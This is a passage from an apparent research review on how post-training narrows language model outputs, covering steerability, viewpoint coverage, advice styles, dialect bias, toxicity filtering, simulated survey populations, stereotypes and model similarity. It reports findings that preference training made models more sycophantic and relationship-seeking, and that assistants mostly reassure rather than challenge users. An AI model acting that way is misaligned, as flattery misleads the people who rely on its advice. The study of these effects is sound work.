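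In RLHF, the share of default answers that took the trained side was 57% with a penalty (β) of 0.1, 90% at 0.02 and 92% at 0.001. The team also trained reward models on data in which a minority of preferences favoured the other side. At the weakest penalty, 0.001, a 75/25 split raised the trained side's share to 93%, about as high as unanimous data did, and a 55/45 split raised it to 70%.

### Failing to recognise a view and declining to give it

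A model might not follow an instruction because it can't identify which answer fits the requested view, or because it can identify that answer but doesn't give it. To distinguish these cases, Dierking and colleagues added a recognition test. They gave the model the same principle, question and options, but asked which option better matches the principle rather than which one it would choose.

Recognition and steerability fell together. The share of questions on which Llama recognised both sides dropped from 76% to 11%, and it could follow both sides on only 0.9%. So on at least 10% of questions it recognised both sides but did not follow both, and on most of the rest it failed both tests. Refusal to follow the instruction therefore accounts for a small part of the loss in steerability.

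The team then took the twelve narrowed copies of Llama and trained them only on recognition questions, without any steering prompts. These are the results on held-out questions:

| Measure | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Follows both sides on request | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |

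The models became more steerable than they were at the start, and most kept their new default. In ten of the twelve copies, at least 92% of default answers still took the trained side. The clearest exception was a copy trained to favour nearer-term outcomes, where the figure fell to 35%. The repair also worked on the political survey questions, where steerability rose from 31% to 66% and the default stayed at 90%.

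This is a promising fix for a developer who wants a fixed default without losing the other views, but it is weaker evidence that lost recognition *causes* lost steerability. The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, and both require the model to pick the option that fits a stated principle, so recognition training may simply be practice for the steering test, as Dierking and colleagues acknowledge.

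Their figures also include cases where steerability does not match recognition. Before training, Llama followed both sides on more questions (88%) than it recognised (76%). On the political survey questions, one-sided training raised recognition from 13% to 33%, while steerability fell from 46% to 31%. If steering depended on recognition, steerability should have risen too.

### Limits of the one-sided design

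Every training example in the SFT runs favoured the same side of the same dimension. An ordinary post-training dataset covers thousands of topics and includes many examples of following users' instructions, which probably protects steerability. The experiment therefore shows that one-sided training can remove a model's ability to argue the other side, but not how much of that ability a typical assistant has lost. GPT-4.1 mini was also a finished assistant before the extra training began, so the results don't compare a base model with an assistant.

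Some of the damage may have little to do with opinions, because the models learned to reply in whole sentences, while the test asked for the letter A or B. In the RLHF runs at a β of 0.1, the models gave the two letters a combined probability of only 13%, and the judge accepted only 69% of their free-text answers as valid, so these models had partly lost the ability to answer at all. The SFT result is more secure, because six of the twelve Llama copies still gave the letters at least 80% of the probability, and none of these could follow both sides on more than 0.9% of questions.

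Each setting had only one training run, so it is unclear how much the results would vary by chance. A useful control would be to train a model to favour one side on half of the questions and the other side on the rest. If steerability also fell in that model, the narrow training format would be a more likely cause than the one-sided content.

### Multiple choice and free text

Critics of survey tests object that users rarely ask a model multiple-choice questions. Santurkar and colleagues raise this point about their own work and leave open whether the lean they measured would appear in conversation. The format can also hide that a model gives balanced answers by default. Developers encourage models to avoid taking sides on contentious issues, but in OpinionQA the models chose the option to refuse as little as 1–2% of the time.

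To compare the formats, Dierking and colleagues removed the answer options and had a judge model rate Llama's written answers from 1 to 7, where 4 was balanced and 7 was fully on the trained side. The default rating rose from 4.0 to 6.1 even though the model had never trained on free text, so the default shifted in both formats.

Training reduced steerability much less in free text than in multiple choice. When told to argue against the trained side, the model scored 6.3 before training and 5.1 afterwards, on a scale where 7 now means full agreement with the requested view. The same model failed nearly every multiple-choice steering question, so it could still write in favour of a view whose matching option it would no longer select. In RLHF, the effect of the penalty also depended on the format. A weaker penalty reduced steerability in multiple choice, but in free text the models with the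 weakest penalty were among the most steerable.

Multiple-choice tests therefore give an early warning with little effort, but free text is the better measure of what users will get. Free text needs careful scoring, because an average of 4 can come from a model that always gives both sides, one that avoids the question, or one that argues strongly for each side half the time. Dierking and colleagues' judge also records whether both positions appear in the text, which helps to distinguish these cases. The evaluator should report the full distribution of scores and read some of the answers.

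A useful addition between the default and steering tests is a prompt that mentions the user's opinion but doesn't ask the model to adopt it. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) describes a free-text test that breaks people's answers into separate claims and counts how many of them a model's reply covers. Coverage fell systematically when the prompt revealed the user's belief. A model that normally gives a balanced survey of views on compulsory voting may give a narrower one to a user who has said they strongly oppose it.

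### How many views one reply covers

A reply that discusses several views needs a measure of its own. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, define

coverage = viewpoints represented in the reply / all viewpoints found among people

The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans and used 60 questions, 15 on politics and 45 on subjects such as religion, family and work. Each participant answered three questions in their own words, voted on other people's answers, and rated how well replies from eight models represented their perspective. The researchers grouped participants who voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. A reply counted as covering a viewpoint if that group gave it an average rating of at least 4 out of 5.

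They found six viewpoints on gun control. A reply that represented supporters of stricter laws (61% of participants) and people with a mixed position (5%) would cover two of the six, or 33%. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by its number of supporters, so this reply would score 66%.

Average coverage ranged from 35% for Gemma 3 27B to 42% for DeepSeek V3. All eight models' replies to each question combined covered only 69% of the viewpoints. On the gun question, seven of the eight models covered none of them. Rankings also depended on the subject. OpenAI's o4-mini came first on the political questions and last on the others when the team weighted viewpoints by size.

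The unweighted figures probably make the models look worse than they are. About 60 people answered each question, so about three of them held the mixed position on guns. One political question produced 19 groups, some of which can have had only one or two members, yet each counted as much as a majority. The weighted average was somewhat higher, at 48%. The benchmark rewards replies that cover many views, but a reply that gives six views a sentence each may get low ratings because all six groups feel only partly represented.

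Coverage also depends on who supplied the list of viewpoints. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends checking that the views in a reply are ones that people actually hold or find defensible. Otherwise a model could raise its score by listing every position it can generate. The survey also advises comparing automated judges with human ones, especially on views that may be unfamiliar to the automated judge.

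Poole-Dayan and colleagues built an automated version of the benchmark, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro predicts participants' ratings. Its ranking of the models correlated strongly with the human ranking (0.88), but it overrated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's coverage by ten percentage points. On the political questions, it estimated coverage at 35% for Grok-4, 33% for GPT-5.1 and 19% for Gemini 3 Pro. Because these estimates could be off by as much as ten points, the gap between Grok-4 and GPT-5.1 is too small to be meaningful, though Gemini 3 Pro's low score is worth checking with human raters. The benchmark included no base models, so it measures how assistants behave now but can't show what post-training changed.

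### Disagreeing with the user

A model that gives advice also needs to be able to take a position, including that the user is wrong. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* found that leading assistants nearly always reassure. It sorts advice by whether it comforts or challenges, and by whether it respects the facts and the person's ability to decide. In this scheme, Healers comfort and Stoics challenge, both constructively. Enablers comfort people by going along with unsupported claims, Doomers are harsh without offering a way forward, and Technicians give neutral practical help.

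Kumar, Vold, Tay and Anderson tracked the reassuring default across checkpoints of Olmo 3. Healer replies made up 27% of the base model's advice, 70% after SFT, 78% after DPO and 74% in the final Instruct model. This share rose in the ratings of all three judge models, but the overall variety of styles fell in the ratings of only one, so the move towards reassurance is better established than the loss of variety.

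In a kind of steering test, the Instruct model had six attempts at responding to each situation. Without guidance, it offered constructive challenge at least once in only 8% of the situations that called for it, compared with 97% for support. When the prompt described the approach a human adviser had taken, the figure for challenge rose to about 22%. The model can therefore challenge people constructively, but it usually doesn't, even with guidance.

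In a further experiment, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity just before it replied. The classifier identified 75% of the situations that called for constructive challenge, but the model offered it in only 5%. This suggests that the difficulty isn't simply a failure to recognise what the situation needs. It doesn't prove that the model uses the information, because a classifier given only a basic numerical summary of the text did nearly as well overall. Still, this failure differs in kind from the one Dierking and colleagues describe, and training the model to recognise what a situation needs might do little to fix it.

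Training on human replies restored variety but lowered quality. The effective number of styles rose from 2.3 to more than 4, about the human level. But where the human adviser had challenged constructively, 57% to 68% of the trained models' replies were Doomer replies. In a blind comparison, 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked these models above the Instruct model only about a quarter of the time.

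A better method used the human replies to guide the approach but not the wording. The Instruct model wrote several replies to each situation, and the researchers kept the one whose approach was closest to the human's. They trained the model on these replies by SFT, then used reinforcement learning to improve quality as scored by a judge model. The resulting model challenged users in 51% of the cases that warranted it and 6% of those that didn't. In a second blind study with 159 people, raters expected its replies to be more helpful in the longer term than the Instruct model's 56% of the time, and liked the two equally well as immediate answers. They also thought its replies slightly more likely to do harm, although the judge models had predicted less harm. The researchers did not follow up people who had received the advice.

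### Whether users want a balanced default

A developer could reply that most people want a cautious, balanced default, so low variety on contested questions is a success. Some evidence supports this. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue that most of the apparent loss of diversity in open-ended answers comes from removing poor content and from writing longer replies that combine the content of several base-model replies.

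People's preferences may also differ less than supporters of personalised models assume. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models without knowing which was which. Some of the conversations were about the participants' values and controversial subjects. Participants preferred a model trained on their own past ratings to a generic one, but it did only marginally better than a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings. A single well-chosen default may therefore please most users nearly as much as personalised models would.

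Neither result shows that current defaults are balanced. The low coverage that Poole-Dayan and colleagues measured suggests that many people don't find their view in the combined reply. They also found that models which other raters had judged more politically neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints. With only seven models, that correlation (−0.41) could easily be due to chance, but a reply can be neutral without covering people's views. For example, "Compulsory voting is a complex issue that each country must decide for itself" is neutral but gives no argument for or against compulsory voting.

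People's preferences in a short conversation are also an uncertain guide to what serves them. In the PRISM-X experiment, training on preferences made the models more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user, and participants rewarded both tendencies. The experiment didn't have participants choose between balanced and one-sided replies, so it can't show that they want balance.

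Even if most users want a balanced default, that doesn't justify a loss of steerability. A student preparing for a debate has to argue the side she was given, and a balanced survey won't help her do it.

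## Testing whom the narrowing disadvantages

Training can make a model's replies more alike in a way that disadvantages some people more than others. One form of unfairness is worse service, where users get poorer answers because of the language or dialect they write in. Another is misrepresentation, where a model inaccurately describes or simulates a group of people, often by making its members too much alike.

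An evaluator can test for worse service by writing the same requests in several dialects and comparing the quality of the replies across dialects, for both the base model and the assistant. Suppose the base model answers 32% of requests correctly in American English and 30% in Nigerian English, and the assistant answers 75% and 60%. The evaluator should report both that the assistant serves both groups much better and that the gap between them has grown from 2 percentage points to 15.

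### Dialects, languages and countries

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, found roughly this pattern in four assistants built on Llama 2 and Mistral. They used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and another guesses a secret word. The model read each transcript up to the correct guess and had to supply the word. The base models succeeded only about 5% (Llama) or 8% (Mistral) of the time, whichever country the players came from. SFT then raised accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points:

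| SFT model built on Mistral | Indian English | Nigerian English | American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | 15.2 | 20.3 | 29.3 |
| OpenChat | 20.3 | 27.9 | 36.3 |

The gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1 points. Preference training changed the results far less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did, so most of the disparity appeared during SFT.

The base models may have understood some dialects better than others, even though the gap was small at the start. They failed at the game more than 90% of the time, which left little room for a difference to appear. SFT may have revealed an existing gap by teaching the models to play. The transcripts also came from different conversations, some of which may have been harder than others. Requests with the same content in each dialect would avoid that problem.

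The results for languages were better. On a reading test in nine languages, most scores rose and none fell significantly. On a second test, where the model had to extract an answer from a passage, the Tülu and Starling assistants improved in most languages, but Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine. Ryan and colleagues trace the difference to the SFT data. About 13% of Tülu's examples were not in English, although its developers had meant to build an English assistant, while Zephyr's data was 99.9% English. All four assistants got worse at extracting answers in Bengali, by 0.8% to 12.7%. Tülu's data contained 71 Bengali examples, and Zephyr's contained none.

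To compare opinions, they used 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. They measured how closely each model's spread of answers matched each country's, then subtracted each other country's score from the United States' score. Before post-training, Llama 2's difference was 0.3 points for Jordan, 1.4 for China and −2.5 for Nigeria. Afterwards, the differences were 4.5, 3.1 and 3.5. The differences for Germany and Australia did not change significantly. All the models were closer to Nigerian than to American opinion before post-training, and closer to American opinion afterwards. Because the measure is relative, it can't show whether a model moved towards American opinion, away from Nigerian opinion, or both.

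A biased reward model doesn't always pass on its bias to the language model trained with it. The reward model behind Starling ranked the United States above 99.4% of other countries in answers to 554 questions such as which country has the best flag. For the countries in a Gallup poll, its ranking had a correlation of 0.85 to 0.93 with that of American adults, depending on the year. But the language model trained with it kept almost the same ranking of countries as its base model. Ryan and colleagues suggest that such questions rarely came up in training, so the reward model couldn't influence the answers.

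### Reward models and African American English

Reward models can also misjudge a reply because of its dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. The researchers then used a set of rules to rewrite the prompts and replies in African American English. Every model picked the preferred reply less often after the rewrite, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

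The errors affected safety as well as helpfulness. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model correctly favoured the refusal. When the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the same model favoured a reply that gave the number.

Mire and colleagues also tested whether reward models give a text a lower score because it is in African American English. With the rule-based translations, all 17 models scored the mainstream version higher. With pairs written by people, only six did, while nine scored the African American English version higher and two showed no clear preference. Part of the apparent bias may therefore be a response to awkward machine-made text. The human-written test is also limited, because its texts were not replies to any prompt.

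A later paper, *The Dialect Tax* (2026), also found unstable preferences in reward models. The models scored isolated words found only in African American English higher than words found only in Standard American English, but penalised longer passages of reasoning in the dialect by amounts that varied with the task and the model. The paper also found disparities in how models split dialect text into tokens, in pretraining and at the time of use, which correcting the reward model would not remove.

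Developers can reduce the gap without making the model worse for everyone else. *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (2026) reports that extra pretraining on deliberately altered text improved results on dialects in 43 of 45 comparisons, by 3.0 points on average. Results on the standard varieties also rose, by 0.8 points.

### Standard English for everyone

A model can understand a dialect and still never use it. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, wrote 287 requests in Standard American English and several other varieties, and followed ten families of open models through each training stage. Their measure of mirroring is

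convergence = (difference between the replies) / (difference between the requests)

where each difference is in how often the dialect's features appear. A score of 1 means that the replies to a dialect request and to its standard twin differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means that they don't differ. Phrases copied from the request don't count.

In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, convergence to British spelling fell from 0.17 in the base model to 0.06 after DPO, and convergence to informal English fell from 0.41 to 0.01. Convergence to African American English was only 0.02 in the base model and close to zero after SFT, so training had little to remove. When asked to write in the dialect, the model used its features at 57% of the rate in authentic text, compared with 1% by default. The default is therefore narrow, but prompting can partly widen it, though a high rate of dialect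 features doesn't make a reply natural or free of stereotypes.

Kou and colleagues then asked whether training treats dialects equally when the replies look equally standard. They took pairs of replies with the same content, one matching the user's dialect and one standard, and calculated

bonus = [g(matched) − g(standard)] for the dialect user − [g(matched) − g(standard)] for the Standard English user

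Here g is the change in a reply's average log probability per token during one training stage. A positive bonus means the stage favoured matching more when the user wrote in that dialect. In all ten families, DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. This result adjusts for reply length and for how likely each reply was beforehand.

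This result is less conclusive than it sounds. The average difference was 0.02 per token, about 2% in probability. The team chose this comparison after registering its analysis plan, and the planned analysis gave a clear effect in only two of the ten families. Social prestige may not explain the difference, because the British and Australian tests concerned spelling, while African American English differs mainly in grammar. Still, an evaluator who read only the replies would have seen no sign of any difference.

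A model may not always be right to mirror its users' dialect, because clumsy imitation can come across as mockery. Kou and colleagues leave that choice to the speakers. They also tried to train a small model to mirror dialect, using preference pairs that rewarded matching the user's dialect and penalised overdoing it. The model mirrored dialects more and didn't start using them with Standard English users. But it met only two of the five criteria the team had set in advance, and it sometimes used dialect even when the user asked for Standard English.

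### Toxicity filters that removed harmless text

Removing abuse from a model's output is a benefit, especially for the minorities who are the targets of much online abuse. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) describes a model trained on text that had been filtered to remove anything a classifier scored as likely to be toxic. Human raters scored the model's continuations of tweets for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. Filtering lowered the average score from 0.11 to 0.02 for tweets in African American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for tweets in White-aligned English, the variety associated with white Americans.

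But early filters also removed a great deal of harmless writing. C4, a large collection of web pages used for pretraining, left out every page that contained any word on a list of banned words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* examined what had gone missing:

| Likely variety of English | Share of pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
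| Other | 7.2% |

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that only about 31% of the removed pages were in largely sexual groups, and that others concerned medicine, science or law. In a hand-checked sample of removed pages, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. The percentages in the table are estimates because a program inferred each page's variety of English from its wording, and they do not establish who wrote the pages.

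*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. It measured *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among, so a higher value means the text is harder for the model to predict. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets mentioning minority identities. The original model's perplexity was about three times higher for African American English than for White-aligned English, and with another method at its strongest setting, it was almost 400 times higher. Crowdworkers also found that the detoxified models went off topic more when they continued tweets in African American English.

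Xu and colleagues blame the labels used to train the toxicity classifiers. Raters who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse. Words such as "gay" and "Muslim" also appear in many comments that attack those groups, so a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of abuse. Stronger filtering then removes more African American English and more mentions of these groups along with the abuse.

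The same faulty classifier can mislead the evaluator. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, some text still received a high toxicity score after strong filtering, but human raters judged most of it harmless. About 30% of one filtered model's flagged outputs contained the word "gay". A developer who kept filtering until the score reached zero would mostly be deleting harmless text.

These experiments used small models and methods that came before today's assistants, so the effects may differ in size in current models. But the problem with the labels could recur wherever people who don't know a dialect judge which replies are harmless.

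### Simulated populations

Some researchers use language models in place of people in surveys and psychology experiments. The models then need to reproduce the differences between people as well as their average answers. In one hypothetical population, half the people always associate jealousy with green and the other half always with red. In another, everyone picks one of the two colours at random each time. Both populations give each colour 50% of the time, but people consistently differ from one another only in the first.

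Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tried to measure this kind of difference in ten open models. In one test, each model played 150 people and named a colour for each of 199 words, twice per person. The researchers varied the temperature, or put a different text before the question for each person: a short description of them, an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, or the same kind of sentence with its words scrambled. They scored each word by

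d = average over people of |W − B| / √2

where W is the distance between one person's two colours and B is the typical distance between colours chosen by different people.

Humans scored 15.8 on average, and every model scored far lower. Models with preference training scored about 0.5 lower than their counterparts without it, a small difference compared with how far both kinds fell below humans. The score is also imperfect because the formula, as printed, takes the absolute difference for each person separately. With only two answers each, people who choose at random can score as high as people with fixed and differing associations.

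The second test is more convincing. The models answered questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, and a statistical method estimated the probability that the population held more than one concept of each thing. For humans, this probability was 43% for animals and 69% for American politicians. Only a few models reached these levels, none of them preference-trained, and preference training lowered the probability by about 8 percentage points. The models also generally showed no more disagreement about politicians than about animals.

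Telling the model that it was, for example, a woman of a certain age, race and occupation from a certain town did little to increase diversity. Across the two tests, unrelated or scrambled sentences increased it more. Murthy and colleagues conclude that demographic labels probably don't capture what makes people's concepts differ.

The study doesn't settle whether base models make better stand-ins than assistants, because nearly all the comparison models had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions. The only true base model, Llama 2, gave so many invalid answers that the team left it out of the results. Reading the probabilities of the permitted answers, as in OpinionQA, avoids invalid replies, but a base model can then match a population well just by spreading its guesses. Fine-tuning on real people's answers seems to work better. In experiments by Skobelev and colleagues, it brought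 the spread of several instruction-tuned models' answers close to that of survey respondents.

Anyone who wants to use a simulated population should therefore check it against real answers that the model hasn't seen. They should separately check the average for each group, the disagreement within it and the differences between groups. Simulations are particularly likely to understate disagreement within groups, because preference training can turn a modest majority into near unanimity, as Slocum and colleagues showed.

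### A kinder tone and the same stereotypes

In 2022, Bai and colleagues had their models complete sentences about people of different races and religions, such as "The Atheist man was very". A program rated how favourable each completion was. RLHF made the completions more favourable for every group, but the team found it hard to tell whether the differences between groups had changed. If one group's average rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and another's from 0.4 to 0.7, both are described more favourably, but the gap is still 0.2. The ratings were also unreliable. For example, a completion describing an atheist who based his values on reason and observation scored close to zero.

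A planned test of gender bias was to compare the probabilities of words like "father" and "mother" after openings such as "The CEO was a". But the RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as the others to continue with any gendered word. Such small probabilities are mostly noise and reveal little about what the models would normally write. An evaluator who saw "father" and "mother" become equally rare might wrongly conclude that the stereotype had gone.

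The team therefore reversed the sentence to "For work, the woman is a" and measured the probability of 76 occupations after 12 pairs of gendered terms. For each occupation O,

bias(O) = average over pairs of ln( P(O after the female term) / P(O after the male term) )

The overall score is the average absolute value of this number. The RLHF models' biases correlated very strongly with those of the models they started from, and their overall scores were higher.

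Bai and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the loss of variety. A model with lower entropy behaves somewhat like the original model at a lower temperature, and the RLHF scores closely resembled those of the earlier model at a temperature of about 0.6. If a model is twice as likely to write "nurse" after "the woman" as after "the man", lowering the temperature to 0.6 raises that ratio to the power 1/0.6, making it about 3.2 before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Narrowing can therefore strengthen a stereotype in a model's output even if the model learns nothing new about gender or nursing.

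Stories can reveal stereotypes that single sentences don't. When Rios-Sialer made Claude 3.5 Haiku begin a love story with a male nurse, the model wrote about same-sex couples more often than when the nurse was female. Even when the opening mentioned a "nurse and his partner", the model sometimes rearranged the story so that the nurse was a woman.

A polite model may also treat people differently when nobody mentions their group. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Hofmann and colleagues, in which models expressed comparatively positive stereotypes about African Americans when the text named their race, but made negative judgements when only the dialect implied it. A fairness test should include both cases. An evaluator could have the model assess the same job applicant several times, stating the applicant's race in some versions and changing only the dialect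 of the cover letter in others.

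## Weighing the gains against the losses in use

A loss of variety costs some users nothing and others a great deal. Someone who asks what dose of a medicine is safe wants one correct answer. A publisher who asks for fifty story ideas has little use for fifty versions of the same one. The balance of gains and losses from post-training therefore depends on the use:

| Use | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
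| One correct answer | Far fewer errors | Little, unless the model's usual method fails |
| One story or poem for one reader | Clearer, pleasanter writing | Some originality |
| Many ideas or stories | More usable ones per attempt | Fewer different ones among those that are usable |
| Random choices and competitive games | None in the tests so far | Behaviour that an opponent can predict |
| Detecting errors by asking again | Fewer errors to detect | Repeated errors that look like certainty |

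### Questions with one correct answer

Training helps most when a user needs one correct answer and will read only one reply. On GSM8K, for instance, Olmo 3's first-attempt accuracy rose from 56% in the base model to 93% in Think. If the base model's attempts were independent, at least one of four would be right 96% of the time, but the user would still have to identify the correct one. A program can do this for code that comes with tests, but a person asking about a medicine usually can't tell which answer is right.

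*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base model Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions, at two model sizes. The post-trained versions scored higher on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of standard tests, but lower on tasks where good answers have to be unpredictable. Models with higher leaderboard scores tended to do worse on those tasks.

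Few users will miss the variety that training removes from factual answers and calculations, because much of it consisted of mistakes. They would miss it on a problem that the model's usual method can't solve, such as the geometry problem that Slocum and colleagues imagine.

### Random numbers, games and poems

West and Potts asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The base models came fairly close to an even spread, with a slight preference for 7. The post-trained models chose 7 much more often and were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread. All the versions share a base model, so this comparison isolates post-training well. But part of the effect may come from the chat format, because each model received the request in its own format.

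The researchers then asked for ten random numbers in one reply. Ten random draws from eleven numbers typically include about three repeats. The base models' lists most often had three, while the post-trained models' lists most often had none. Avoiding repeats makes the overall counts more even, and three of the four larger post-trained models had more even counts than the base model. An evaluator who checked only the counts would wrongly conclude that these models were more random.

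A predictable model is easier to beat in games. Suppose a model plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. An opponent who knows this will always play paper, winning half the rounds and losing a fifth. West and Potts tested models against a program that could read the model's probabilities before each move. They also tested hide-and-seek, where the model picks a hiding place and the program searches the most likely one. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses for the larger models.

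| Player | Rock, paper, scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, SFT only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, SFT and DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full training | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Real opponents can't normally read a model's probabilities, so these scores are close to a worst case. But anyone who can play against the same assistant thousands of times can estimate those probabilities. West and Potts suggest that an agent bargaining for a user would need to be less predictable. They add that losing unpredictability may make models safer, since unpredictable strategies are often useful in competitive and deceptive settings.

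In four poetry contests, each on a different topic, crowdworkers compared pairs of four-line poems for originality, pleasantness or overall preference. Each contest had five poems from the base model and five from each of two post-trained models. The base model wrote the most original poem in every contest but never the most pleasant one. People's overall preferences correlated at 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality, so training on preferences like these would favour pleasant poems over original ones.

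This test used only 60 poems, and originality can be hard to tell from oddity. The base model's winning coffee poem is about caffeine, adenosine and neurotransmitters, which some readers will find fresh and others awkward. Most readers who want a single poem will probably prefer the assistant's, since the base model's poems had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15.

### Repeated names and plots in fiction

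A reader who asks a model for one story can't tell that its heroine has the same name as the heroines of many other stories. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, measured this repetition in 20 models and four languages. They calculated the chance that two characters, picked at random from a model's stories, have the same first name. With ordinary prompts, the average was 7.3%. A writer who chose every name at random from a list of 14 would produce about the same rate.

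Names such as Elara and Elias recur especially often. The favourite names differ between models and languages, and turning on written reasoning didn't change the pattern. The study doesn't compare these models with their base models, so the 7.3% figure doesn't measure how much of the repetition post-training caused.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe more direct evidence from Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring story pattern involving a character named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. This supports the view that fine-tuning data can give a model a cliché, at least when the data repeats it often enough. Mozo Quesada and colleagues also cite research that found human plots seven to nine times as diverse as those of models.

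### The "Artificial Hivemind"

If every model had different habits, a user could get variety by switching between them. Jiang, Chai and colleagues tested whether models also resemble one another in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, chose 100, and sampled 50 replies to each from every model. The main results cover 25 models.

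Similarity here means the cosine between the replies' embeddings. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its replies had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. For replies from different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in an advertisement for iPhone cases. Two Qwen models produced identical mottos for a page about success and wealth, though this is less surprising because they come from the same developer.

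Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible replies to the same request will look similar. Replies to unrelated requests have a typical similarity of only 0.11, which is a very easy standard to beat. Jiang and colleagues present this comparison only to give a sense of the scale.

To find a better standard, Schaeffer and colleagues took replies from 43 of the original models and looked for pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the team sorted the ideas. Between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of same-request pairs in the original study, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models do repeat ideas, but much less than a similarity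 of 0.8 suggests.

The best-known example in the original paper is a plot of metaphors about time, with a large cluster around rivers and a smaller one around weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled what each metaphor compared time to. In the replies from the 43 models, 90% mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving, while the rest used many other images. After this correction, the metaphors still look at least as concentrated as before. However, time was an unusually favourable topic for showing this concentration, as it was among the least varied of 12 topics the team tested on 15 newer models.

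Jiang and colleagues also found that the 50 most similar replies to each request came from about eight different models on average. They would all come from one model if each model had its own distinct style, and from about 22 of the 25 models if the models were indistinguishable. Eight is closer to one than to 22, so switching models should still bring some variety.

Neither team has a reliable sample of human replies to the same requests. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers might also choose that comparison often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from crowdworkers, but didn't use them because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

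Other studies do compare models with people. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that product ideas from AI were better on average than human ideas but more like one another. People were no more willing to buy the human-designed products after an AI had rewritten the descriptions, so better wording doesn't explain the higher quality of the AI ideas. AI ideas also varied less than human ideas in data from three other studies, with differences from small to very large. *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (Dolan, 2026) describes a similar result from Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett, who found that chatbots matched or beat people on individual creative tasks, but that their answers closely resembled one another's.

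It is still unclear why models resemble each other. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and training on other models' output as possible causes, but they didn't test them. They found that reward models' scores matched human ratings less well among replies that people considered about equally good. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because any two measures correlate less over a narrow range of quality. But if a reward model scores two equally good answers differently, training will favour one of them for no good reason.

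### More variety among good replies

The best evidence against a simple story of loss comes from Shypula and colleagues, who found that preference-trained models can offer more variety once quality counts. At first sight, this conflicts with a comparison by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*. They sampled ten replies to each of a set of open-ended requests from Llama 3 8B and from its Instruct version:

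| Model | Distinct answers in ten | Average quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (base) | 8.13 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 2.58 | 7.62 |

The base model gave 3.15 times as many distinct answers as the assistant, but the assistant's quality score was 5.95 times as high. The quality ratio means less than it seems to, because it depends on where the scale starts. Wang and colleagues followed the NoveltyBench procedure, which scores quality from 1 to 10. On such a scale, subtracting 1 from both scores would keep the models in the same order but raise the ratio to about 24. It is safer to say that the base model's average quality was near the bottom of the scale.

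The count of 8.13 includes bad replies, which explains most of the apparent conflict. Suppose every reply scores either 1 (useless) or 8 (good). An average of 1.28 then means that 4% of the base model's replies are good, and an average of 7.62 means that about 95% of the assistant's are. Someone who samples ten replies from each will usually find no good ones from the base model and nine or ten from the assistant, with perhaps two or three different answers among the assistant's good replies.

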